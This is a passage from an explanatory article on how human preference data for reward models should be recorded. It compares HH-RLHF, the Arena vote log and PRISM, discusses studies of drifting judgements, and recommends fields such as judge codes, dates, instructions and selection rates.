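| Judge | Not recorded | Code derived from a network address | Code linked to a background survey |
| Instructions | In the paper, not with each pair | Voting buttons | Type of conversation requested |
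| Date | Only the collection batch | Time of each vote | Time of each conversation |
| Reasons | None | None | Ratings of what mattered, and written comments |

A team could test a reward model on HH-RLHF but couldn't find out whether a few people supplied most of its errors. The Arena log has the opposite problem. It can show how voters changed but can't test a reward model, because it has no text. (The Arena votes in PPE do come with text.)

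PRISM is the most complete of the three, but each participant had their own conversations, so it rarely contains several people's judgements of the same output. None of the three records what happened after someone used an answer.

### Do people's preferences drift?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the dates in the Arena log to study drift. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

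For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, and it rose in every pair. Returning voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share did not change in 2024.

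Harder prompts could explain some of this. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, topic features and difficulty tags, but the log has no text, so they could not check for subtler changes in the prompts. A "returning voter" may also be several people who share a network address.

Old comparisons are therefore safer to reuse than old pass marks. Suppose a grader reproduces the 2023 standard perfectly on those 14 pairs and rejects both answers 15.5% of the time. The 2024 voters rejected both 23.3% of the time, so the grader must disagree with at least 7.8% of their votes, and a pairwise test would not reveal the disagreement.

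The stable ranking is reassuring, but it is an average over many topics and could hide changes in what voters value. For example, voters may now care more about accuracy and less about style, and the two changes could have cancelled out in the totals.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by estimating each month's change in harshness from other models' pairs and subtracting it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A team can make the same kind of correction by including the same reference outputs in every round of labelling. This adjusts all the rounds in an archive to a common standard, but adjusting them to today's standard would require someone to judge the reference outputs today.

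Individuals can also change their minds within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The same six choices appeared twice in every session, and the analysis covered the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. If someone departs at random 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time.

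When Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, models from sessions further apart agreed less. Random slips should be equally common whether two sessions are a day or a week apart, so they don't seem to explain this drop. Some people also started to consider fewer factors. They may have settled on a principle or got bored, and the choices alone don't show which. The study lasted at most two weeks, so it doesn't show how opinions change over years.

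### What to record

Each field in the table below would have prevented or exposed a problem that researchers have actually met.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full text of the prompt and every output shown, with model versions | The Arena log cannot test a reward model |
| How items reached the judges, and which outputs nobody judged | New search systems lose credit for good results that nobody labelled |
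| Several judges for some items, and repeat verdicts from the same judge | Slips look the same as lasting disagreement |
| A code for each judge, with relevant expertise or group | Nobody can tell whether one person's taste dominates, as it may in *TASTE* |
| Exact instructions and the purpose of the output | Annotators imagine different searchers for the same query |
| Reasons | A considered change of mind looks the same as fatigue |
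| Confidence, with "tie", "both bad" and "can't judge" as options | A forced guess counts as much as a firm preference |
| Date, with reference items in every round | Rising standards look like worse outputs |
| Whether a label is original, copied or from a model | One verdict can pass for 42,000 |
| Later outcomes for chosen and rejected outputs | Backtesting has nothing to test against |

An archive should include the instructions given to workers, even when the task was a simple choice. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful of two replies. Anyone who had only their choices, without the instructions, would assume that the more harmful reply was the better one in every pair.

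An archive should record how likely each kind of output was to be sent to the judges. Suppose a company sent its reviewers every output that drew a complaint but only one in 50 of the rest, and collected 1,000 verdicts on each group. A reward model that is right on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second scores 80% on the archive. But the second group represents 50,000 outputs, so the model's accuracy on everything the company produced is about 89.6%. Nobody could calculate this later without the one-in-50 figure.

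Collecting repeat verdicts and verdicts on reference items need not take much time. If judges contradict themselves about 20% of the time, 250 repeated items are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. A team needs about 400 verdicts on reference items in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting, with a standard test, a change as large as the one in the 14 Arena pairs. At three minutes per verdict, 400 verdicts take 20 hours.

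Using several judges per item costs more, so a team might send only a random tenth of the items to a second and third judge. Recording judges' identities raises privacy concerns, but a random code and a broad description such as "five years of tax practice" are usually enough.

If the judges are about to leave, the team should first ask them to judge some items again and give their reasons, because nobody else can supply these. The team can often collect dates and selection rules later, since they may survive in old emails and software logs. It can also collect outcomes later if someone keeps the rejected outputs and checks them as carefully as the chosen ones.
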